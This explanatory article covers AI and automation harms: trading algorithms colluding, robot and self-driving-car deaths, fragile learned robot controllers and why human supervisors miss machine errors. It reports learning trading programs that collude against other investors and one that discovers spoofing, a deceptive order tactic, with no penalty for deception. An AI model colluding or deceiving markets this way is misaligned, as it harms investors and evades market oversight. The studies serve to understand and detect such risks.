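Economists first studied learned collusion with programs that set prices in shops. Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a day when both charge a high price and €6 when both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns €15 that day. But if the rival responds with two days of low prices, the first seller gains €5 and then loses €8, so undercutting no longer pays. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that Q-learning programs could learn such an arrangement by themselves. The programs charged prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them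 to cooperate.

Those programs worked in a predictable market where no seller had private information. Financial markets are noisier, and traders do not see who has bought what. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether collusion could arise there too, using a simulated market in which several Q-learning programs repeatedly trade on information about an asset's true value. Other participants trade at random ("noise traders") or react to the price without following the news ("information-insensitive investors"). A market maker sets the price.

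A simplified example shows why the programs would gain from buying less. An asset is worth €110, its price starts at €100, and every unit the programs buy raises the price by €1. Each program pays the final price for all its units.

| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 | 3.33 | €106.67 | €11.1 | €11.1 |
| Both hold back | 2.50 | 2.50 | €105.00 | €12.5 | €12.5 |
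| Only B holds back | 3.75 | 2.50 | €106.25 | €14.1 | €9.4 |

Both programs earn more if they both hold back than if they compete, but each could earn still more by buying aggressively while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price ends up further from the asset's true value, and anyone who sells without knowing that value gets €105.00 instead of €106.67.

Across a wide range of simulated market conditions, the trading programs earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues found that this happened in two ways, which they call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

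In the "intelligent" way, the programs use the last price as a signal. In the example, a final price of about €105 means that both programs held back, while a higher price suggests that one of them did not. The programs learn to hold back after a moderate price change and to trade aggressively after a large one. Aggressive trading works as a punishment because it lowers everybody's profit for a while.

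The programs arrive at this by trial and error, without planning it. At first they all act largely at random, and aggressive trading looks most profitable against random opponents. As they explore less, they all trade aggressively, so their profits shrink and they lower their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that holding back is more profitable when the last price change was moderate. Once they all hold back, most price changes are moderate, so each program keeps holding back. Aggressive trading is still most profitable after a large price change, so they keep using the punishment too.

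This works only if the price is informative. In the example, a program that deviates from the others raises the price by €1.25, which nobody can detect if noise traders typically move it by €5. The mechanism also fails if there are too few information-insensitive investors.

In such noisy markets the programs still colluded in many of the simulations, because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose cautious trading always earns €5, and aggressive trading earns €17 or loses €5 with equal probability, for an average of €6. For simplicity, the program ignores future profit. It starts with the correct estimate of 6 for aggressive trading and uses $\alpha = 0.1$. If its first aggressive trade loses money, the estimate falls to $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4.9$. That is below 5, so the program switches to cautious trading and doesn't correct the estimate unless it explores again. If the first trade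 makes money, the estimate rises to 7.1 and the program keeps trading aggressively, but a later run of losses can still make it switch.

A trading program tends to abandon a strategy for good after bad luck, but the effect of good luck fades as the program keeps using the strategy. Programs are therefore more likely to drop strategies with variable results, even if those strategies are better on average. Dou and colleagues call this flaw "over-pruning". When all the programs have become too cautious in this way, they all earn more than they would under competition.

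In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues report that less random trading in their simulated markets strengthens collusion based on price signals but weakens collusion that comes from faulty learning. Programs that use price signals profit mainly at the expense of information-insensitive investors, while programs that learn badly make most of their profit from noise traders. A reform that makes prices more informative could therefore protect one group while leaving the other more exposed to losses.

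### Would this happen in a real market?

Some critics object to calling this behavior collusion. Aaron Brown, in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), argues that collusion means a secret agreement and cannot exist "without agreement, communication, or intent". His definition fits ordinary usage, and it may matter in deciding whether a firm has done wrong. But the investor who sells at €105.00 loses the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable, and this aim does not depend on anyone's intent.

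The objection that simulations are much simpler than markets is harder to answer. The simulated programs face the same few opponents in every round, trading a new asset whose true value is revealed at the end of the round. Real firms enter and leave, change their programs and trade assets whose true value nobody ever learns. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. In July 2025 it was a working paper without peer review, although the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it.

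The simulated programs also all used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues write that this helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. They admit that a more advanced algorithm could disrupt the collusion that comes from faulty learning, but they doubt that any firm would adopt one, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because trading firms have long competed on speed even though this is expensive for all of them, and a firm that expects its rivals to upgrade has good reason to upgrade first.

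Field evidence is easier to collect for shop prices than for trading. A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found higher profit margins where competing stations seemed to have adopted pricing software. In places with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from the pattern of price changes.

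Dou and colleagues cite Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, who noted that high-frequency trading programs were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. His observation does not measure how much investors lose. Trading programs that learn are in use. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, and trading platforms have begun to offer bots that use it.

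Testing for collusion would be difficult even with complete trading records. Programs may trade less aggressively because they have learned to collude or because large orders move the price against them, and the two look much alike. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how the programs would have traded under competition, which is easy to calculate in a simulated market but not in a real one.

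### Learning to manipulate

A program that learns from profit alone could also discover spoofing. Suppose it has 1,000 shares to sell. It places an order to buy 50,000 shares slightly below the current price. Other programs treat this as a sign of strong demand and raise their bids by 5 cents. The learning program sells its 1,000 shares, cancels the big order and makes an extra €50. If the objective is profit, the €50 counts like any other gain, with no penalty for the deception.

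In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise its behaviour. He then replaced the spoofer with a simple program that learned to seek profit. This program found that spoofing was its most profitable strategy, even though it had no example to copy. Finally, Byrd used the recogniser to reduce the learning program's rewards for spoofing. The learning program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

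The result depends on other traders continuing to react to false orders. In a real market, they might learn to ignore these orders, which would make spoofing less profitable. Sarao used the technique for years, which shows that traders do not always learn quickly.

Sarao's intention was also easier to establish, because he had asked for software that would place and cancel the orders, and prosecutors could use his messages as evidence. A firm whose program had learned the same tactic on its own might not know about it. The firm would see a profitable program that cancels many orders, as many honest market makers do because they must constantly update their prices.

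### Many firms with similar models

Trading programs can act together simply because they are similar, even if they haven't learned to collude or manipulate. Suppose ten funds each use a model that wrongly triggers a sale of €10 million of shares on 5% of days. If the models' errors are independent, the funds mistakenly sell €5 million a day on average, and the chance that all ten sell on the same day is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the average is still €5 million, but on one day in twenty they sell €100 million together. There may not be enough buyers for that many shares, even in a market that easily absorbs a €10 million sale.

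The damage grows if the models also react to falling prices. The funds' first sales push the price down, which triggers more selling by all ten models, in a loop similar to that of May 2010. Unlike in 2010, no single seller is large enough to attract attention beforehand.

In August 2007, before machine learning was common in trading, several American funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that the other funds held for much the same reasons and forced them to sell as well.

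Learned models could make trading programs resemble each other more often. Dou and colleagues note that trading firms often build on similar underlying models, and compare this to competing shops all taking their prices from one supplier's software. Even firms that build their own models may end up with similar ones, because they train them on the same price histories and reward them for the same thing.

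In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also considered the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. This second danger is more speculative, because crises are rare, so a model has few opportunities to learn from them, and a single firm would have to be large to cause one. The first danger only requires many firms to make the same reasonable choice of model.

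A firm cannot detect this danger by testing its own program. In the ten-fund example, each model has a 5% error rate whether or not the others make the same errors. Only someone who can see all ten funds' positions, such as a regulator or an exchange, could tell the difference before they all sell.

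## How do robots and their controllers injure people?

A blow from a robot arm can't be undone, whereas exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the flash crash of 2010. Robot safety therefore depends much more on keeping people out of reach or stopping the machine in time. Most of the recorded robot-related deaths in the United States involved conventional industrial robots, and more than half happened during maintenance.

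### An arm that repeats its path

As a conventional factory arm moves through its stored positions, its controller compares the actual angle $q$ of each joint, many times a second, with the angle $q^*$ that the program calls for at that moment. It then sets the motor's turning force. In the simplest version,

$$\tau = k\,(q^* - q)$$

If something blocks the arm, $q$ stops changing while $q^*$ moves on, so the gap between them widens and the motor pushes harder. Factories want this because an arm must not sag when it picks up a heavy part, but the controller responds the same way when the arm is pressing on a person's chest. The arm keeps pressing harder until the motor reaches its limit or a separate monitor cuts the power.

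A robot's control program has no information about the people nearby unless engineers add sensors. In 1979, an automated machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into the storage rack to get some by hand. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* recounts that the machine kept working during the half hour before anyone found his body.

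Factories put robot arms behind fences. The gate has an interlock, a switch that cuts the arm's power when somebody opens it. A light curtain does the same when somebody breaks a beam. Neither necessarily detects a person who is already inside. If one worker goes in and another closes the gate and presses the start button, the interlock does not prevent the arm from restarting. Lockout is meant to prevent this. Everyone who enters hangs a personal padlock on the main switch and keeps the key, so the power stays off until the last person has come out.

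Some jobs have to be done with the power on. For example, a technician who wants to see why a gripper misses its part has to watch it move. Robots have a manual mode for this, which limits the arm's speed, commonly to 25 centimetres a second, and moves it only while the technician holds down a switch. A slow arm can still crush someone against a wall, but the technician usually has time to release the switch and stop it.

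### Why repair and restart are so dangerous

A robot that has stopped moving may still be on, waiting for a sensor to signal that a part has arrived, and a worker who clears a jam or wipes the sensor can trigger that signal. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In another case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim.

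Checking a repair can be as dangerous as making it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces a US government record of a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee went into a cell of three robots to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart them to test the adjustment. During the third cycle, the employee stepped into the working area of one robot, which came down on the employee's head.

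Workers also bypass safeguards. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the power. He accidentally started the robot, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. In a US case from 1984, an operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, according to *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier and had apparently thought the back of the robot was safe.

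These cases are old, but similar accidents still happen, and not only with robots. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *안전장치 해제된 사이···청년 하청노동자 또 숨졌다* reports that a 28-year-old contractor died in July 2026 inside a metalworking machine at a car-parts factory in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. The interlock that should have stopped the machine while he was inside was switched off. The repair was scheduled for the next day, so whoever started the machine had no reason to expect him there.

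### How many people do robots kill and injure?

Layne, who worked at the US institute for workplace safety research, searched national records of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "laser guided". The search and a manual check found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, or fewer than two a year. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths. In 32 cases, the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power.

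Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases (59%). The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Nobody knows how many hours workers spend on maintenance, but it is probably a small part of the time they spend near robots. If it were 5% of that time, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work near a robot.

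The share of deaths that happened during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. This may partly reflect better records, because from 2011 the forms had much more room to describe what happened. The number of deaths stayed at seven to nine every five years or so, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen a good deal.

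Any count of robot-related deaths depends on the definition of a robot. Hackaday reports at least 61 US deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne notes that there is no agreed definition and that the official injury codes have no separate category for robots.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed 77 severe US accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones. It recommends sensors that can detect individual limbs and measures to reduce finger amputations. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

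The largest collection of injury claims comes from Ohio. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims over twenty years. About 85% were for medical treatment and at most a week off work, but six people who could never work again accounted for about half of the $8.3 million in total costs. The count is broad, including workers who strained their backs loading parts for a robot and at least 202 cases in which the robot had no power at the time.

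Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards may have helped, but the fall could also have other causes, because the study does not divide the claims by the number of robots or of people working near them. Employers that insure themselves are missing from the data. The study also classes three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but this is not evidence against the newer arms designed to work beside people. Its definition of collaboration covers applications such as welding and handling materials, and its data begin years before such arms were common.

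Robots also take over dangerous work. ITIF (2025), a US think tank, summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019, in which a 10% rise in the number of robots per worker was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries but only 0.07% fewer deaths. IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, a post by researchers on the website of the robot industry's trade body, reports lower injury rates even after accounting for changes in employment, which suggests that injuries did not fall simply because robots replaced workers. Factories that buy robots may also spend more on safety in other ways, so robots may not account for the whole reduction.

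### Two deaths in Goseong and one in Michigan

In November 2023 a robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong County, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and was checking the sensors of one that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The arm pushed him against the conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. The robot had apparently identified him as a box, according to the Korea Times (2023), which cited a news agency that cited the police.

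The police soon gave a different account. In the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, the officer leading the investigation describes the robot as "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced one that used AI. Another police official, speaking anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. He rejected the idea that the robot had confused a human with a box.

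If this is right, the sensor detected a box correctly. A more accurate box detector would not have saved the man, because the robot would still have reached for the box he was holding. The robot needed a separate way to detect people, or somebody needed to cut its power before he came within reach. The police thought at first that human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were also investigating its design.

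In April 2025, Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old repairman, died at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. He was working on a large washer for engine parts while the plant prepared to build a new engine. A robot arm carried parts to and from the washer. According to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian report based on the Detroit News, two colleagues had left him alone while they took a break. A few minutes later, one of them found him trapped between the arm and a conveyor belt.

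Adams's widow is suing, claiming that the plant had neither adequate guards nor safe working procedures. She also claims that someone had "electronically bypassed" a safety mechanism with a special key, which the car news site ClubAlfa calls a "cheater key", and that this let Adams work on the washer while the arm could still move. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. Fives Cinetic, which supplied the washer, replies that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe procedures.

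Two days before the fatal accident, a worker reported that the robot system had moved while in a test mode. A programmer at Fives Cinetic speculated to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a far-left outlet that has campaigned on the case, that the arm moved because it had received a signal that the washer was ready for a part. If so, it may have carried out a normal step of its program while a person was in the way. A judge has refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the lawsuit, and the official safety investigation was still open in August 2026.

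On 21 September 2026 a robot at a food factory, again in Goseong, fatally injured a contractor in his 40s, who died four days later. Seoul Shinmun reports, citing police, that he and an older colleague went under a stopped packing robot to check it. The colleague came out first, mistakenly thought the other man had too, and restarted the robot, which crushed the contractor against the floor.

The company, which is linked to the food maker Ottogi, gives a different account of what the man was doing and who should have known he was there. According to the company's version in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사* (이, 2026), workers stopped the robot during a test, left the area and restarted it without noticing that he was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. Under either account, his own padlock on the main switch would have prevented the restart. Police and the labour ministry are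 still investigating.

There is no sign that a learned controller caused any of these three deaths. The packing robot may have used software to recognise products, but both accounts attribute the death to the restart, not to the recognition software.

### From camera images to movement

A learned controller does three jobs. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of what is around the robot. A policy then chooses the next movement, and actuation turns that choice into motor commands. In symbols, the policy is a function

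$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors report at time $t$, $a_t$ is the movement and $\theta$ again stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In a vision-language-action model, one network handles both perception and policy. Given an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", it puts out small changes in the position of the gripper, often many times a second.

Developers can train such a network on demonstrations, in which people steer the robot through a task and the network learns to predict their movements. They can also let it learn by trial and error, usually in simulation, because a simulated arm can drop things and hit the table a million times without breaking anything. No simulator gets friction, weight and lighting exactly right, so developers vary these at random during training to keep the policy from relying on particular values.

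Varying the simulator's conditions during training protects the robot only against the kinds of variation its developers thought of. A simulator that contains no people also gives the policy no penalty for hitting one, just as the box-moving robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had no penalty for breaking a vase.

Learned controllers also make it harder to plan a fence. An engineer can predict where an arm will go if it follows a programmed path, but a learned controller could in principle move the arm anywhere its joints allow, so the fence has to enclose the arm's whole reach. Many buyers want learned robots because they hope to use them without a fence, in places where people also work.

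### What happens when someone moves the camera?

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Leading models complete about 95% of them under the original conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks with seven kinds of change, including changes to the camera position, the lighting and the arm's starting position. Modest changes to the camera position and the arm's starting position reduced success rates to below 30%.

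Geometry helps explain the fall. Knocking a camera round by 5° shifts the image of a cup one metre away by as much as moving the cup nearly 9 centimetres sideways. A policy that has learned to link places in the image with arm movements will then reach for the wrong spot. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a change of viewpoint or starting position disturbs the link between what the robot sees and how it should move.

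Starting positions cause a further problem, because errors build up. The recordings in the LIBERO-Plus dataset average about 156 frames at 20 frames a second, going by the totals in *Libra-VLA* (2026). Suppose that in each frame a policy has a 0.1% chance of moving the arm into a position that its training did not cover. The chance of getting through a whole task without this happening is

$$0.999^{156} \approx 0.86$$

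so about one run in seven goes astray. If the arm starts in an unfamiliar position, the policy has that problem from the first frame, and the demonstrations may contain no example of how to recover.

Newer models do much better overall, but they have very different weaknesses. The next table compares the success rates that two papers from 2026 report for their own models.

| What changes | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May) | *ΔWAM* (2026) (October) |
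|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Lighting | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Starting position of the arm | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Arrangement of the objects | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% |

The October model had the best overall result in its paper's comparison, 87.8%, but a factory that often rearranges its workbench would apparently do better with the May model.

A robot controller can do well in tests of one kind of change and still fail under another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model that had the highest success rate of those compared, 88.1%, when the camera image was noisy. When the camera moved, the same model's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8%.

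Comparisons between papers need some care because the tests differ. Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, and LIBERO-Plus leaves it in place when moving the main camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view so that the robot cannot rely on it, and warns that its scores are therefore not comparable with the usual ones. It also tests a real robot with a camera in a new place, which most of these studies do not.

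These simulated scenes contain no people, and a failure usually means that a bowl didn't end up on its plate. The results are good evidence that learned controllers can be fragile, but they don't show how often one would injure somebody. A robot that misses a cup and stops is a nuisance, but the danger is greater if the robot also relies on that camera to keep clear of people, because a single knock to the camera would then disrupt both its task and its ability to avoid them.

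### The Tempe crash

Self-driving cars are the best-documented robots with learned parts, because they travel on public roads and their systems record detailed data. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

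The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and vehicle |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path |

The software used the classification to predict where she would go. It generally treated an "other" object as standing still, and it assigned a vehicle or a bicycle a path along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and started its prediction over, even though the sensors had followed her walking steadily across the road for several seconds.

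The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. People do this every day, so an ordinary event was enough to expose the gap.

Even after the software recognised the emergency, it was designed to wait one second before reacting, while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, since it was not designed to brake fully when a collision was no longer avoidable. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

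A rough calculation shows how much time there had been. A car at 44 mph travels 19.7 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, it stops within

$$\frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

The car covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it could have stopped in time if it had braked at any point in the first four seconds after it detected her. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have been slightly too late to avoid the collision, but it would have slowed the car to about 17 mph, a speed at which pedestrians usually survive being hit.

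The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The NTSB named the operator's looking at her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. That ranking is debatable because, although the operator could have prevented the crash, Uber had chosen to rely on her as the last safeguard, and its engineers could have foreseen that people would sometimes cross the road in the dark.

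A later accident shows that stopping does not always end the danger. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was designed to pull over. It did so with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over after a collision is a sensible rule, but it is safe only if the software has correctly located the people nearby.

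### Waymo's record and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has by far the largest safety record of any such company in the United States. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

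It would be hard to explain all of these large differences by the choice of comparison. But the researchers' employer has an interest in the result, and the figure for serious injuries is based on a small number of crashes. The distance was also too short to say much about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would average about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and would have none about half of the time.

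Crash rates can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in about three months. Waymo changed its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported further violations after the software change. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. None of the violations reported by then had injured a child.

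Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses a year and fails to stop for 1% of them. If a child steps into the road during one in a thousand of these failures, the fleet will hit a child about once in ten years. Until then, its crash rate will probably look excellent. Every car runs much the same software, so the whole fleet shares the fault, but Waymo can correct all its cars at once if it finds the right change.

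Later that January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The estimate is plausible because a computer can start braking sooner than a person, but fast braking doesn't help if the software does not treat a school bus as a reason to stop.

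### Humanoid robots

There is little public evidence of injuries from humanoid robots, which are still new in workplaces. The clearest claim about their strength comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure AI, filed against the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure denies his account and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

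A study group of the engineering association IEEE has examined how two-legged robots can injure people by falling, regardless of the robot's strength. The usual way to make a factory arm safe is to cut its power. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

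## Why do the people supervising these systems miss their errors?

Uber put an operator in its test car to catch the software's mistakes, but she did not prevent the crash in Tempe. People who supervise a machine may trust it too readily, stop looking because errors are rare, lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or have no time to act. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, more time, rather than more training, might help someone who has half a second to respond, but it will not help someone checking a translation who cannot read the original text.

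### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which leads people to miss problems the machine hasn't flagged and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in 1999 that people miss unflagged problems, using students who watched gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that usually prompted them when a reading needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt them, they responded to only 59% of the events, even though the gauges showed the problem. Students without the aid responded to 97%.

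In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. They made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

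Some of this trust is reasonable. If a program is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, the reviewer will make half as many mistakes by always accepting the program's answer as by ignoring it. But a reviewer who always accepts the answer catches none of the program's errors, so the employer is paying for a check that has no effect.

### When errors are rare

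Loss of vigilance is a separate problem that affects even people who don't trust the machine at all. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

Even in short tasks, people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many of these misses came from pressing "no" too quickly, and that people caught most of them if they could correct their last answer. Later experiments with harder images still found that people missed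 more when targets were rare.

Reviewers can become less effective as a machine improves, because they may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a document-reading program makes errors on 5% of 10,000 forms and a clerk misses a tenth of them, so 50 errors get through. The developers then cut the error rate to 1%, but the clerk, who now sees few errors, misses 30% of them, so 30 get through. The program makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 40%.

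A whole organisation can also miss rare errors. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, fined Cambridge English £875,000 in 2026 over software that marked the listening and reading parts of an international English test. The software compared typed answers with a list of accepted ones and used no machine learning. Over two years, it marked 93,865 answers wrongly in 7.7 million tests, until Cambridge English noticed the fault while updating its error-monitoring system. Fewer than 1% of the tests had a wrong listening or reading result. Nearly all the corrections to overall scores were half a point on a 0 to 9 scale, so few candidates would have had an obvious reason to complain.

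### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the position of people who supervise automated factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, she argues, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also have to monitor a system that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

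Her other main point is that operators get worse at a job they rarely do by hand, but have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Later research has supported her on vigilance, but the evidence on skill is more mixed. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' manual flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

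In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics may have lost some skill after the clinics introduced software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

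### Too little time to take over

Ordinary drivers face the same handover in automated cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers need to take back control, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car on a motorway at 110 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. The averages in individual situations ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds, depending partly on how urgent the situation was and what the driver had been doing.

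Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, but regaining full control can take longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Warning time therefore matters. If Uber's car had sounded its alarm when it first detected Elaine Herzberg, a driver with average reactions would have had time to stop.

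Drivers supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. They apparently expected the car to act, so the problem was too much trust more than inattention.

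Attention reminders can also become routine. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They learned to respond just in time to keep the warnings from escalating.

### Checking a language one cannot read

Doctors who use machine translation may be unable to judge the result even when they have plenty of time. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of help on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. Bilingual doctors had already judged 13 of the translations inadequate.

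All 65 doctors first decided without help. Thirty then repeated the task with a label from quality-estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human one. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which Google Translate produced by turning the Chinese back into English.

The main score took account of confidence. Each doctor rated confidence from 1 to 5, gained that number for a correct decision and lost it for a wrong one. As a percentage of the maximum, the score is

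$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{28}\sum_{i=1}^{28} \pm\frac{c_i}{5}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in decision $i$. Without help, the two groups averaged 11.2 and 7.9. A doctor who always chose a confidence of 3 and was right 60% of the time would score 12, so the unaided doctors were not doing much better than guessing. The quality labels raised the first group's score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference to the second group's score.

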